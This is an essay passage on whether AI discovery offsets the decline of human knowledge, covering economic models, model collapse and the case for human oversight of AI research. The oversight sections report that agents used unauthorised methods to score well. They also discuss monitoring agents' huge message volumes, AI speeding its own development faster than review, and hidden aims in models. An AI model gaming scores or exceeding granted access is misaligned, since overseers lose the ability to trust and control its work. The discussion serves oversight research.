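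MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the model, warns that public knowledge will still erode unless AI's contribution is "very strong". By this test, AI's contribution must be at least as large as the human contribution it displaces.

Kallel and El Louadi criticize Acemoglu and colleagues for holding AI's contribution fixed. In their simplified version of the model, it grows with AI's accuracy. If the same technical progress produces better advice and more discoveries, effort falls while τ rises. Proposition 15 shows that better advice lowers the stock of knowledge and a larger τ raises it, but it does not determine the combined effect.

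Kallel and El Louadi also point out that AI could increase λ, the general knowledge that each unit of human effort yields. A doctor might use it to turn a difficult case into a published report, or a programmer to turn a quick repair into instructions that others can follow. People could then share more knowledge even if they learned less in total.

### If AI discovery depends on human knowledge

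In the extension, AI keeps discovering at the same rate even when people know almost nothing. But the cases so far suggest that AI might discover less if people knew less. In every case where the record shows who chose the problem, people did, and OpenAI's agents solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem using an approach that two mathematicians had introduced.

The reasoning of Acemoglu and colleagues about the trap extends to this possibility, which they do not examine. With an elasticity above 4, human effort is too small to matter when knowledge is near zero, so AI has to replace the Σ²X² that drift removes. Suppose that AI discovery also shrinks with the square of human knowledge, so that τ = cX² for some constant c. The trap survives if c is below Σ², because discovery never covers the loss, and disappears if c is above Σ².

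If AI discovery (τ) shrinks more slowly than the square of human knowledge (X²), the trap disappears whatever the constant. This would happen if halving human knowledge also halved AI discovery. If halving human knowledge cut AI discovery to an eighth, the trap would remain, because discovery would shrink faster than the loss it had to offset.

Escaping the trap may bring little benefit. If AI discovery in each period equals a tenth of the existing stock of knowledge, with Σ² = 1 and no human effort, knowledge moves away from zero but settles at X = 1/11, where people's general judgements are right about 24% of the time.

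Nobody knows which relation is realistic. An AI system retains what it learned in training even when people stop studying a subject, and it could keep proving theorems about old problems. But general knowledge in the model has to keep up with a changing world. In medicine, for example, people have to recognise new diseases, run trials and notice when an old treatment no longer works. AI discovery would depend less on human knowledge if AI systems could do more of this themselves.

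### What a single discovery term leaves out

The extension assumes that everyone in the community receives AI's discoveries and can use them. A result that a company keeps private adds nothing to general knowledge, even if it improves the company's products. Drug companies already keep much of their research private, and AI does not remove their reasons for doing so.

A published result can also be too hard for most people to use, like the methods behind the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In the example above, if people could absorb only a tenth of a discovery inflow of 10, the effective inflow would be 1, and the stock would settle at 0.62 instead of 0.92.

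Explaining a discovery also takes human effort, which accurate advice discourages. If what people absorb is proportional to their effort, the discovery term becomes k·e for some constant k, and the total inflow becomes (λ·I + k)·e. Discovery then has the same effect as better pooling. It lets a community tolerate more accurate advice, but zero knowledge remains a trap when the elasticity is above 4. The extension's most reassuring result therefore requires some discoveries to reach people without effort on their part.

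AlphaFold comes close to meeting this requirement because a biologist can look up a predicted structure in a free database without knowing how the system works. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not meet it. Kallel and El Louadi therefore call for institutions that ensure machine-made insights are "validated and absorbed into the public stock".

Society also has many stocks of knowledge, while the model includes only one. AI discovery has been strongest in mathematics, where proof checkers are fast and theorems do not become false. Drift is a greater problem in medicine and finance, where reliable checks are often slow. A proof about fluid flow does not help a doctor recognise a new virus, so knowledge could grow in one field and collapse in another. Kallel and El Louadi likewise expect any collapse to be confined to fields where people readily give up learning.

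*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models these differences between fields by comparing how much new information AI-made and human-made data contain. The game of Go is the favourable case, because AlphaGo Zero improved by playing against itself. In this case, more use of AI produces better data, which encourages still more use. In the opposite case, firms first replace all human labour with AI, but the AI produces poor data, so later AI systems perform worse. Firms then return some of the work to people, and AI ends up doing about 70% of production.

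That study estimates that generative AI's data are 8% as good as human data. The estimate rests on experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which models got worse when trained on AI output. It is therefore a poor guide to the value of AI results that have passed a proof checker or a laboratory test, though it may be more accurate for unchecked text.

### Whether people are learning and sharing less

Evidence about human effort is as important as evidence about discovery, because the test is whether AI adds more than it displaces. The best-known figure comes from a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, cited by Kallel and El Louadi, which found that the number of questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured the fall against similar platforms and against regions with restricted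 access to ChatGPT, so a general decline in online forums is unlikely to explain it. The number of questions continued to fall afterwards.

Acemoglu and colleagues report a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where Liang Lyu and colleagues found that people read and wrote less on topics for which ChatGPT is a good substitute.

These figures do not show that people stopped solving problems, because programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats with AI or to internal company pages, as Kallel and El Louadi point out. In that case, less human skill would be lost, but much of the loss to the public would remain. Other programmers cannot search someone else's chat as they can Stack Overflow, so they benefit only if the answer reaches them another way, such as through an AI model trained on the conversation.

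Evidence about AI's effect on individual skills is mixed. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) concludes that handing mental work to AI can slow the learning of new skills and weaken existing ones. The risk depends on how people use AI, and basic mental abilities may be less vulnerable. In an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, most people who wrote essays with a language model could not quote from them afterwards. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence because the study was small and short.

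Other studies find that AI makes people more productive. Customer-support workers resolved problems faster with its help, and the least experienced gained most. If people use the time they save to work on harder problems and publish what they learn, general knowledge could grow. Structural biologists, for instance, kept experimenting after AlphaFold arrived. But faster work isn't evidence that people share more of what they learn.

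#### Measuring the elasticity

None of these studies shows whether the elasticity is above 4, because nobody has measured how much the reward for asking questions has changed. A 25% fall in Stack Overflow questions would mean a low elasticity if the reward had halved, but a high one if it had fallen by 5%.

Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or companies that adopt AI assistants at different times and tracking how much each contributes to public repositories and documentation. However, they define elasticity as how effort responds to the accuracy of AI, while the threshold of 4 applies to how effort responds to the reward. A study using their definition could show whether people contribute less as AI improves, but its result would not be directly comparable with the threshold.

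They also expect large differences between occupations. Licensing rules, legal liability and professional pride give doctors, lawyers and engineers reasons to keep learning even when AI gives good answers. Other people may learn only to get an immediate answer, and would stop learning sooner.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' collapse model, the accuracy of AI advice stays fixed, and the advice becomes useless because people can no longer interpret it. Another proposed test of the model looks for a decline in accuracy. It rests on a misreading by Kallel and El Louadi, who say the model predicts that AI recommendations will eventually get worse as human knowledge declines. Finding that AI advice remained accurate would therefore not refute the model.

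#### People who keep teaching

The model also assumes that everyone is alike and that nobody passes on knowledge for its own sake. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every human society includes older people who spend much of their effort helping the young. Retired doctors and senior engineers may keep teaching no matter how good AI advice becomes. Robbins notes that their contribution would act like the discovery term in Proposition 15, so zero would no longer be a resting point.

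The mathematics supports this as long as the teachers keep contributing. But experienced teachers were once novices, so if young people stop learning, there will be fewer such teachers a generation later. Teachers' knowledge will also go out of date unless they keep learning. Robbins's proposal to pay senior practitioners to check and correct AI output would address part of this problem by giving people a reason to gain long experience.

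#### What counts as general knowledge

Kallel and El Louadi raise two broader objections. First, the model measures all general knowledge with a single number, although AI may affect its parts differently. They expect AI to replace memorised facts and routine procedures most easily, understanding of causes less easily, and the ability to frame problems and judge answers least of all. People could lose some knowledge of facts and procedures while getting better at framing problems and judging answers. Second, the model cannot represent new skills that AI makes valuable.

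Kallel and El Louadi's other objection is historical. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations had similar fears about printing and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi think these false alarms should make people more sceptical of new ones. But they accept that AI differs from earlier tools in an important way, because it can replace people's reasoning as well as store the results.

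### Narrower answers

Discovery does less to prevent the narrowing that Peterson described. A new result begins as rare knowledge, perhaps in a single paper that few people have read. AI systems may leave it out if they favour common answers. AI could then discover more each year while the public heard about a smaller share of the results. Researchers may also study a narrower range of topics.

*RAG Collapse* shows how quickly answers can converge without retraining. Its simulations repeatedly turned an AI system's answers into articles and gave them back to the system as sources. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the system ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. For one question about the best performers on the streaming site Twitch, after five rounds each performer appeared in either all ten answers or none.

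The simulations exaggerate the risk in one respect, because they didn't add new human-written articles over time. They also left out factual questions with one right answer, where agreement is desirable. Knowledge collapse threatens a newly proved theorem less than a minority view in economics, although an AI system can still fail to mention the theorem.

The risk also depends on how people share AI systems. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one noisy observation, then learn from one another and from AI. The AI trains on their current beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If a single system serves everyone and updates too quickly, it keeps repeating beliefs it has already influenced, and no way of weighting people's views reliably improves what they learn. Separate systems for particular topics or communities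 do improve learning.

In that model nobody learns anything new from outside after the start, so it does not show what a steady flow of discoveries would do. It suggests, though, that those discoveries would be more useful if people could get them through several specialised sources.

AI can also counteract the narrowing of knowledge by finding rare knowledge, as GPT-5 did when it found forgotten solutions to Erdős problems. Whether AI makes rare knowledge more or less widely known depends on what people ask for and how the system searches.

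### Remedies for model collapse

Model collapse is easier to prevent than a decline in human learning, because developers can choose what their models train on. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* points out that every remedy that works adds information from outside the loop of models training on model output. These remedies include new human text, data saved from earlier training rounds, and verifiers that check AI output.

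The same study tested some of these remedies with a simple word-prediction model trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After the model had trained only on its own output for 12 rounds, the text contained 20% of its original rare words. When 10% of each round's text came fresh from the book, 49% of the rare words remained, and when half did, 86% remained. Keeping all the earlier text preserved every rare word.

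Saved data can protect what people already know, but they are less helpful when facts change, because someone still has to find out what has changed. In another experiment, small language models learned where 2,000 fictional people lived, and 40% of the people moved between rounds. With 30% fresh text, models that built on the previous round's model gave an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with 8% for models that started each round from the original pretrained version.

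A verifier can supply part of that information. The paper cites work by Yunzhen Feng and colleagues and by Bingji Yi and colleagues as evidence that checking synthetic data can prevent model collapse. Many of the mathematical results use this process, with Lean rejecting invalid proofs however convincing they look. The protection depends on the verifier's quality, since a verifier can raise a model only to the verifier's own level.

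Choosing text that only looks plausible has the opposite effect. When a small language model kept the half of its output to which it assigned the highest probability, the text retained only 5% of its rare words, compared with 57% when the half was chosen at random. Selecting for correctness can also reduce variety, because a model may keep producing one kind of correct answer. Verification is therefore better at removing errors than at preserving variety.

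*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* also models the people who write the new text. In the basic version, each person either learns a fact for themselves, at a cost, or asks an AI model trained on what people write. As more people ask the AI, it becomes less reliable, until learning for oneself is worth the cost again. If learning a fact costs 30% of the value of a correct answer, the AI ends up right 70% of the time. With 5% of facts changing in each round and no text written directly by AI, about 12% of people have to keep learning for themselves.

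This outcome is less severe than the collapse in Acemoglu and colleagues' model because bad AI answers give people a reason to learn again. In their model, AI advice stays accurate, so people never have that reason.

If people can test an AI answer with a sixth of the effort of finding out themselves, and do their own research only when the answer fails, the average benefit rises from 70% to 93% of the value of a correct answer. This result comes from equations and simulations, not real users. It also requires people to have something to check the answer against, which a programmer usually has but an investor choosing a pension may not have for decades.

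## What AI discovery changes in the case for human oversight

People also oversee AI research. They check the results, choose the problems and can stop the work. Two arguments support this oversight, and AI discovery affects them differently.

The knowledge argument is that AI research needs people because only they can supply new ideas and catch errors. The control argument is that people should decide because they live with the consequences and an AI system's aims may differ from theirs.

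### The knowledge argument

Half of this argument, the claim that AI systems cannot supply new ideas, is false because they have already done so. Jedlička writes that a scientist's role can now shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

Whether people are still needed to catch errors depends on the verifier. Lean finds invalid steps more reliably than a human referee, although someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. AI can also do some checking of proofs written in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes Aletheia, in which one system writes proofs and another looks for flaws and returns the proofs for revision. In February 2026 Aletheia had the best result in a contest called First Proof, solving six of the ten unpublished problems.

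In materials science, by contrast, noticing that A-Lab's compounds might not be new required chemists who knew about disorder. The knowledge argument is therefore weak in mathematics but still strong where tests are slow or ambiguous. It will get weaker as automatic checks improve, so anyone who defends oversight on this ground alone should expect to give up that defense eventually.

### The control argument

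Even if an AI system never made a scientific mistake, people would still have to live with its choices about what to study and publish. They should therefore have a say in those choices, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent despite usually knowing far more than the patient.

The concern about an AI system's aims is different, because better evidence about how AI systems behave could reduce it. But Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI warn that, even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

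AI discovery makes human oversight more important, because a system that can find an unexpected proof may also find an unexpected way to cause harm. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the speed of AI development. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, says that mathematicians can see this speed for themselves and do not have to rely on AI companies' claims.

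The control argument supports keeping people able to set goals, inspect the work and stop it, but it doesn't require them to approve every step. Airline passengers, for example, accept an autopilot partly because a pilot can take over. The argument doesn't establish which people should hold this power. An AI company's executives could hold it, but most of the consequences would fall on others.

### The cost of delay

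The main objection to oversight is that delay also harms patients. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Google DeepMind puts deaths from cirrhosis, the result of severe liver scarring, at 1.4 million a year. If a new drug could prevent a tenth of them, about 140,000 more people would die for each year it was delayed. In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on AI, but they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and mention treatments for diseases among the benefits.

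This objection is strong against reviews that take months and find nothing, but much weaker against clinical trials, because without trials nobody would know which drugs were cures. In much of biology, cells and patients also take longer to respond than a committee takes to decide, so a week of human review adds little to a project that lasts years.

Human review slows research most where AI can do nearly everything else quickly. In pure mathematics, that delay rarely harms anyone. In AI research, it could hold back useful systems, but fast research also leaves less time to notice a dangerous one. The acceptable delay depends on the chance of irreversible harm, for which there is no reliable estimate.

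### Checking: more ideas than anyone can test

*Conjecture Machines* argues that AI agents have made scientific ideas easy to produce in large numbers, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Google DeepMind makes such agents and would benefit if governments paid for more laboratories to test the agents' ideas, as the essay recommends. But the company's GNoME project supports the claim that testing lags behind, because nobody has tried to make most of the crystals on GNoME's list.

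Suppose an agent proposes 50 ideas a week and a laboratory can test five. The backlog then grows by 45 a week. Even if the laboratory doubled its capacity, the backlog would grow by 40 a week, so choosing which ideas to test matters more than testing slightly faster.

AI can help with that choice too. In the study of liver scarring, the co-scientist suggested three drugs, and Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two others from his own expertise and reading. Two of the co-scientist's drugs worked, while neither of Peltz's showed any benefit. Five drugs are far too few to show whether the AI or the expert chooses better, but the result is a reason not to assume that the expert does.

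Errors add to the work of checking AI output. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the co-scientist project, warns that one invented claim on page ten can invalidate an entire output, and finding it may take a specialist. Automated laboratories could relieve part of the backlog, and the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of them. However, they suit only some fields and cannot speed up cell growth.

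Scientific publishing has a similar backlog. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). On 1 October, arXiv introduced a stricter submission limit for everyone, which it called a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) gives the limit as two papers a month and notes that it applies only to the person submitting. A team of four could therefore submit eight papers a month by taking turns.

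Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was about 4% more than in September. The cap did not end the surge, though one month of data can't show how many papers would have arrived without it.

The cap also limits the number of papers regardless of quality, so a researcher can post two poor papers but has to hold back one of three careful ones. It doesn't apply to companies that publish elsewhere. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub. One person would have needed 30 years to post them to arXiv under the new rule.

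### Understanding: results people can confirm but not follow

Confirming a result can be much faster than understanding it. For example, mathematicians might confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis long before they understood it. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, calls this problem "proof indigestion".

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground". More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

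Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that some mathematicians value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, and that their attitude is no less legitimate. He accepts that people learn from trying to solve a problem, even when they fail. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those. He didn't find a proof, but the attempt later helped him understand polynomials much better.

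Proofs and Prompts published two other responses in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, called understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and pointed out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, thought the medallists should have criticised their own institutions too, because universities have for decades rewarded people for producing papers and it is odd to blame machines for producing them efficiently.

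OpenAI's mass release in October drew a harsher statement from the Association for Human Mathematics, which called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association also said OpenAI had ignored the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose first statement had advised AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) explains that OpenAI's response to the medallists had prompted the group's formation, but that AGMAI's nine members are unpaid and independent of the company.

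An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny and would correct errors or withdraw papers it could not repair, according to 金融界's machine-written news summary *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). This response addresses whether the papers are correct, but the Association complained mainly about who decides how mathematics advances.

Mathematicians were divided over the release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and calls those solutions deeply creative. Henry Wilton, whose field the release transformed overnight, says that open problems are a shared resource that gives researchers long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and that a company can use up hundreds of them at once. He expected checking and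 digesting the results he cared about to take months.

The Association went too far in denying that the release advances mathematics. Sauer learned something from it, and outside researchers have since proved its matrix multiplication result again. The objection to the speed of the release is more persuasive, because OpenAI could have released the same papers in stages, with a readable explanation of each, and mathematics would have lost very little by waiting.

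Henry Bradford's reaction is the most relevant to knowledge collapse. He worries that talented young people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning to do research. In the economists' terms, AI has cut the reward for effort, and nobody knows how strongly students will respond. Daniel Litt, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), sees a chance that human expertise in mathematics will disappear. If it did, people could still run proof checkers, but they could no longer tell whether the theorem being checked was the one they wanted.

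Outside mathematics, people often use things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Long experience with patients made up for the missing explanation. A new drug designed by AI has no such history, so the less anyone understands it, the more testing it needs.

### Choosing: who decides what AI investigates

If machines come to make the discoveries, mathematicians may not get to decide which questions to pursue. Alex Davies of Google DeepMind can imagine a future in which mathematicians make those decisions and work to understand the machines' results. But OpenAI chose the roughly 4,000 problems behind its October release, and most mathematicians learned of the choice only when they saw the answers.

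Karthik Ganapathy, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement on AI and mathematics, told UC San Diego that research directions normally emerge from years of thought among groups of mathematicians. He considers the power of AI companies a direct challenge to mathematicians' independence in choosing those directions. Laboratory scientists could face the same challenge. *Conjecture Machines* asks what funders should do if agents propose the leading hypotheses for a whole field, each with an expensive plan for testing it. A government that simply followed the list would be letting the agents decide how to spend public money.

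Some questions are dangerous to answer. A laboratory test can show whether a protein binds to its target, but not whether anyone should make it. Mistakes about what to publish are also harder to correct than mistakes in a proof. OpenAI withdrew three faulty manuscripts within a day, but nobody can withdraw a working recipe for a more harmful virus once others have copied it.

One response is to limit biological design, as Anthropic did when it blocked protein design in its most capable public model. The block could not remove the public design programs that Claude had used, but it withheld the expert judgement that Claude had added, which a person without specialist training would lack.

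The limit also affects people who have good reasons to design proteins, such as developing treatments. A company could give verified laboratories fuller access, but it would have to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. Another option is to restrict access to data. *Conjecture Machines* notes that sensitive collections in genomics and virology already come with rules on who may use them, and suggests developing secure, auditable ways for agents to analyse them. Such rules would cover every company's model, whereas a block on one model leaves other companies free to set their own limits.

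### Conduct: how an agent gets its result

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents trying to score well had used methods that nobody had authorised. A verifier cannot rule this out because it checks only the answer, and a proof is equally valid whether the agent found it by reasoning or by breaking into someone's files.

People therefore have to oversee the work as well as the result, but the agents can produce too much work for people to read. The agents that solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem exchanged 2.7 million messages. A person who read one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 22 years to finish. Overseers have to limit what agents can reach and rely on automatic monitors to select the messages worth reading. Those monitors may be AI models too, so people also have to test them.

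### When AI does research on AI

AI research is a special case because a discovery can speed up the system that makes the next one. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that generates programs and builds on the best ones, has helped design Google's next generation of AI chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors.

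Computers can check some results in AI research quickly. They can measure within minutes whether a program runs faster, for example, and quick automatic checks like this helped AI succeed in mathematics. But neither a faster program nor a high benchmark score shows that a new model is safe, so AI could improve its abilities faster than anyone can check its behaviour.

When AI speeds up AI research, it puts pressure on human oversight. Suppose a new model takes seven months of research followed by three months of human review. If each model cuts the research time for the next by 20%, then after ten rounds the research takes about three weeks. The review still takes three months, so its share of the total time has grown from 30% to 80%. A company racing its competitors would have the strongest reason to shorten the review at the point when the models had changed most.

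Anthropic proposes that AI companies publish three measurements: the share of their AI research that AI performs, how well people can oversee and interrupt agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk teams. Outside access is important because a company's own figures are weak evidence when the company profits from moving quickly.

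### Proposals to set a pace

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that leading AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control.

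This is the control argument applied to a whole industry, and it applies even if AI can make discoveries. Its weakness is that companies would be setting limits on themselves. A company that stopped at a limit could lose customers to one that did not, so the agreement would need outside verification or a law to enforce it.

Any such agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR who doubted that perplexity was exactly right but considered it much better than counting computing power, because companies keep finding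 ways to get more from the same chips.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures on a closely related measure and offered to collaborate. He agreed on the purpose, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", where recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI. But he argued that the proposed measure is easy to game and leaves out much of what makes models capable. It describes a model after it has learned from text but before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good answers. A cap on perplexity would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

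In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved over time at 52% of the overall rate (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the leading private models behave the same way, capping perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially since companies facing a cap would concentrate on improvements it didn't cover.

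The mathematical discoveries are another reason to doubt that limiting a model's perplexity would be enough to control discovery. Running ten times as many agents as OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes might solve harder problems without changing the model's perplexity. An agreement would also have to cover how many agents a company runs and what they are allowed to do.

### Discovery without action

Some researchers would rather limit what AI can do than how much it can know. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

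A medical researcher could use Scientist AI to estimate how likely a molecule is to reduce scarring in the lungs. It might give a probability of 30%, along with the competing explanations, and the researcher would then decide whether to run a trial. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a safeguard on ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that chance was too high.

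Many of the discoveries so far suggest that such a design could still be useful. The co-scientist and AlphaFold, for example, ran no experiments. Other discoveries relied on more freedom. Anthropic's agents found the ART repeats while following a tangent through a database, and OpenAI's agents ran code and exchanged ideas for days. A system that only answered questions might have missed both results unless a person had thought to ask about them.

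The writer Gwern Branwen made a similar objection to passive AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A system that chooses which data to collect and which calculations to run will tend to learn more than one that waits for questions, so companies will prefer it. A user could also turn a question-answering system into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal, then carries out that action. Scientist AI would therefore need rules about who can connect it to other software.

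It is also hard to confirm that a trained model has no hidden aims, and nobody has demonstrated the full design at the scale of today's leading systems. Even if the design worked perfectly, someone would still have to decide which questions people should be allowed to ask, because a system with no goals could still give an accurate answer to someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous.
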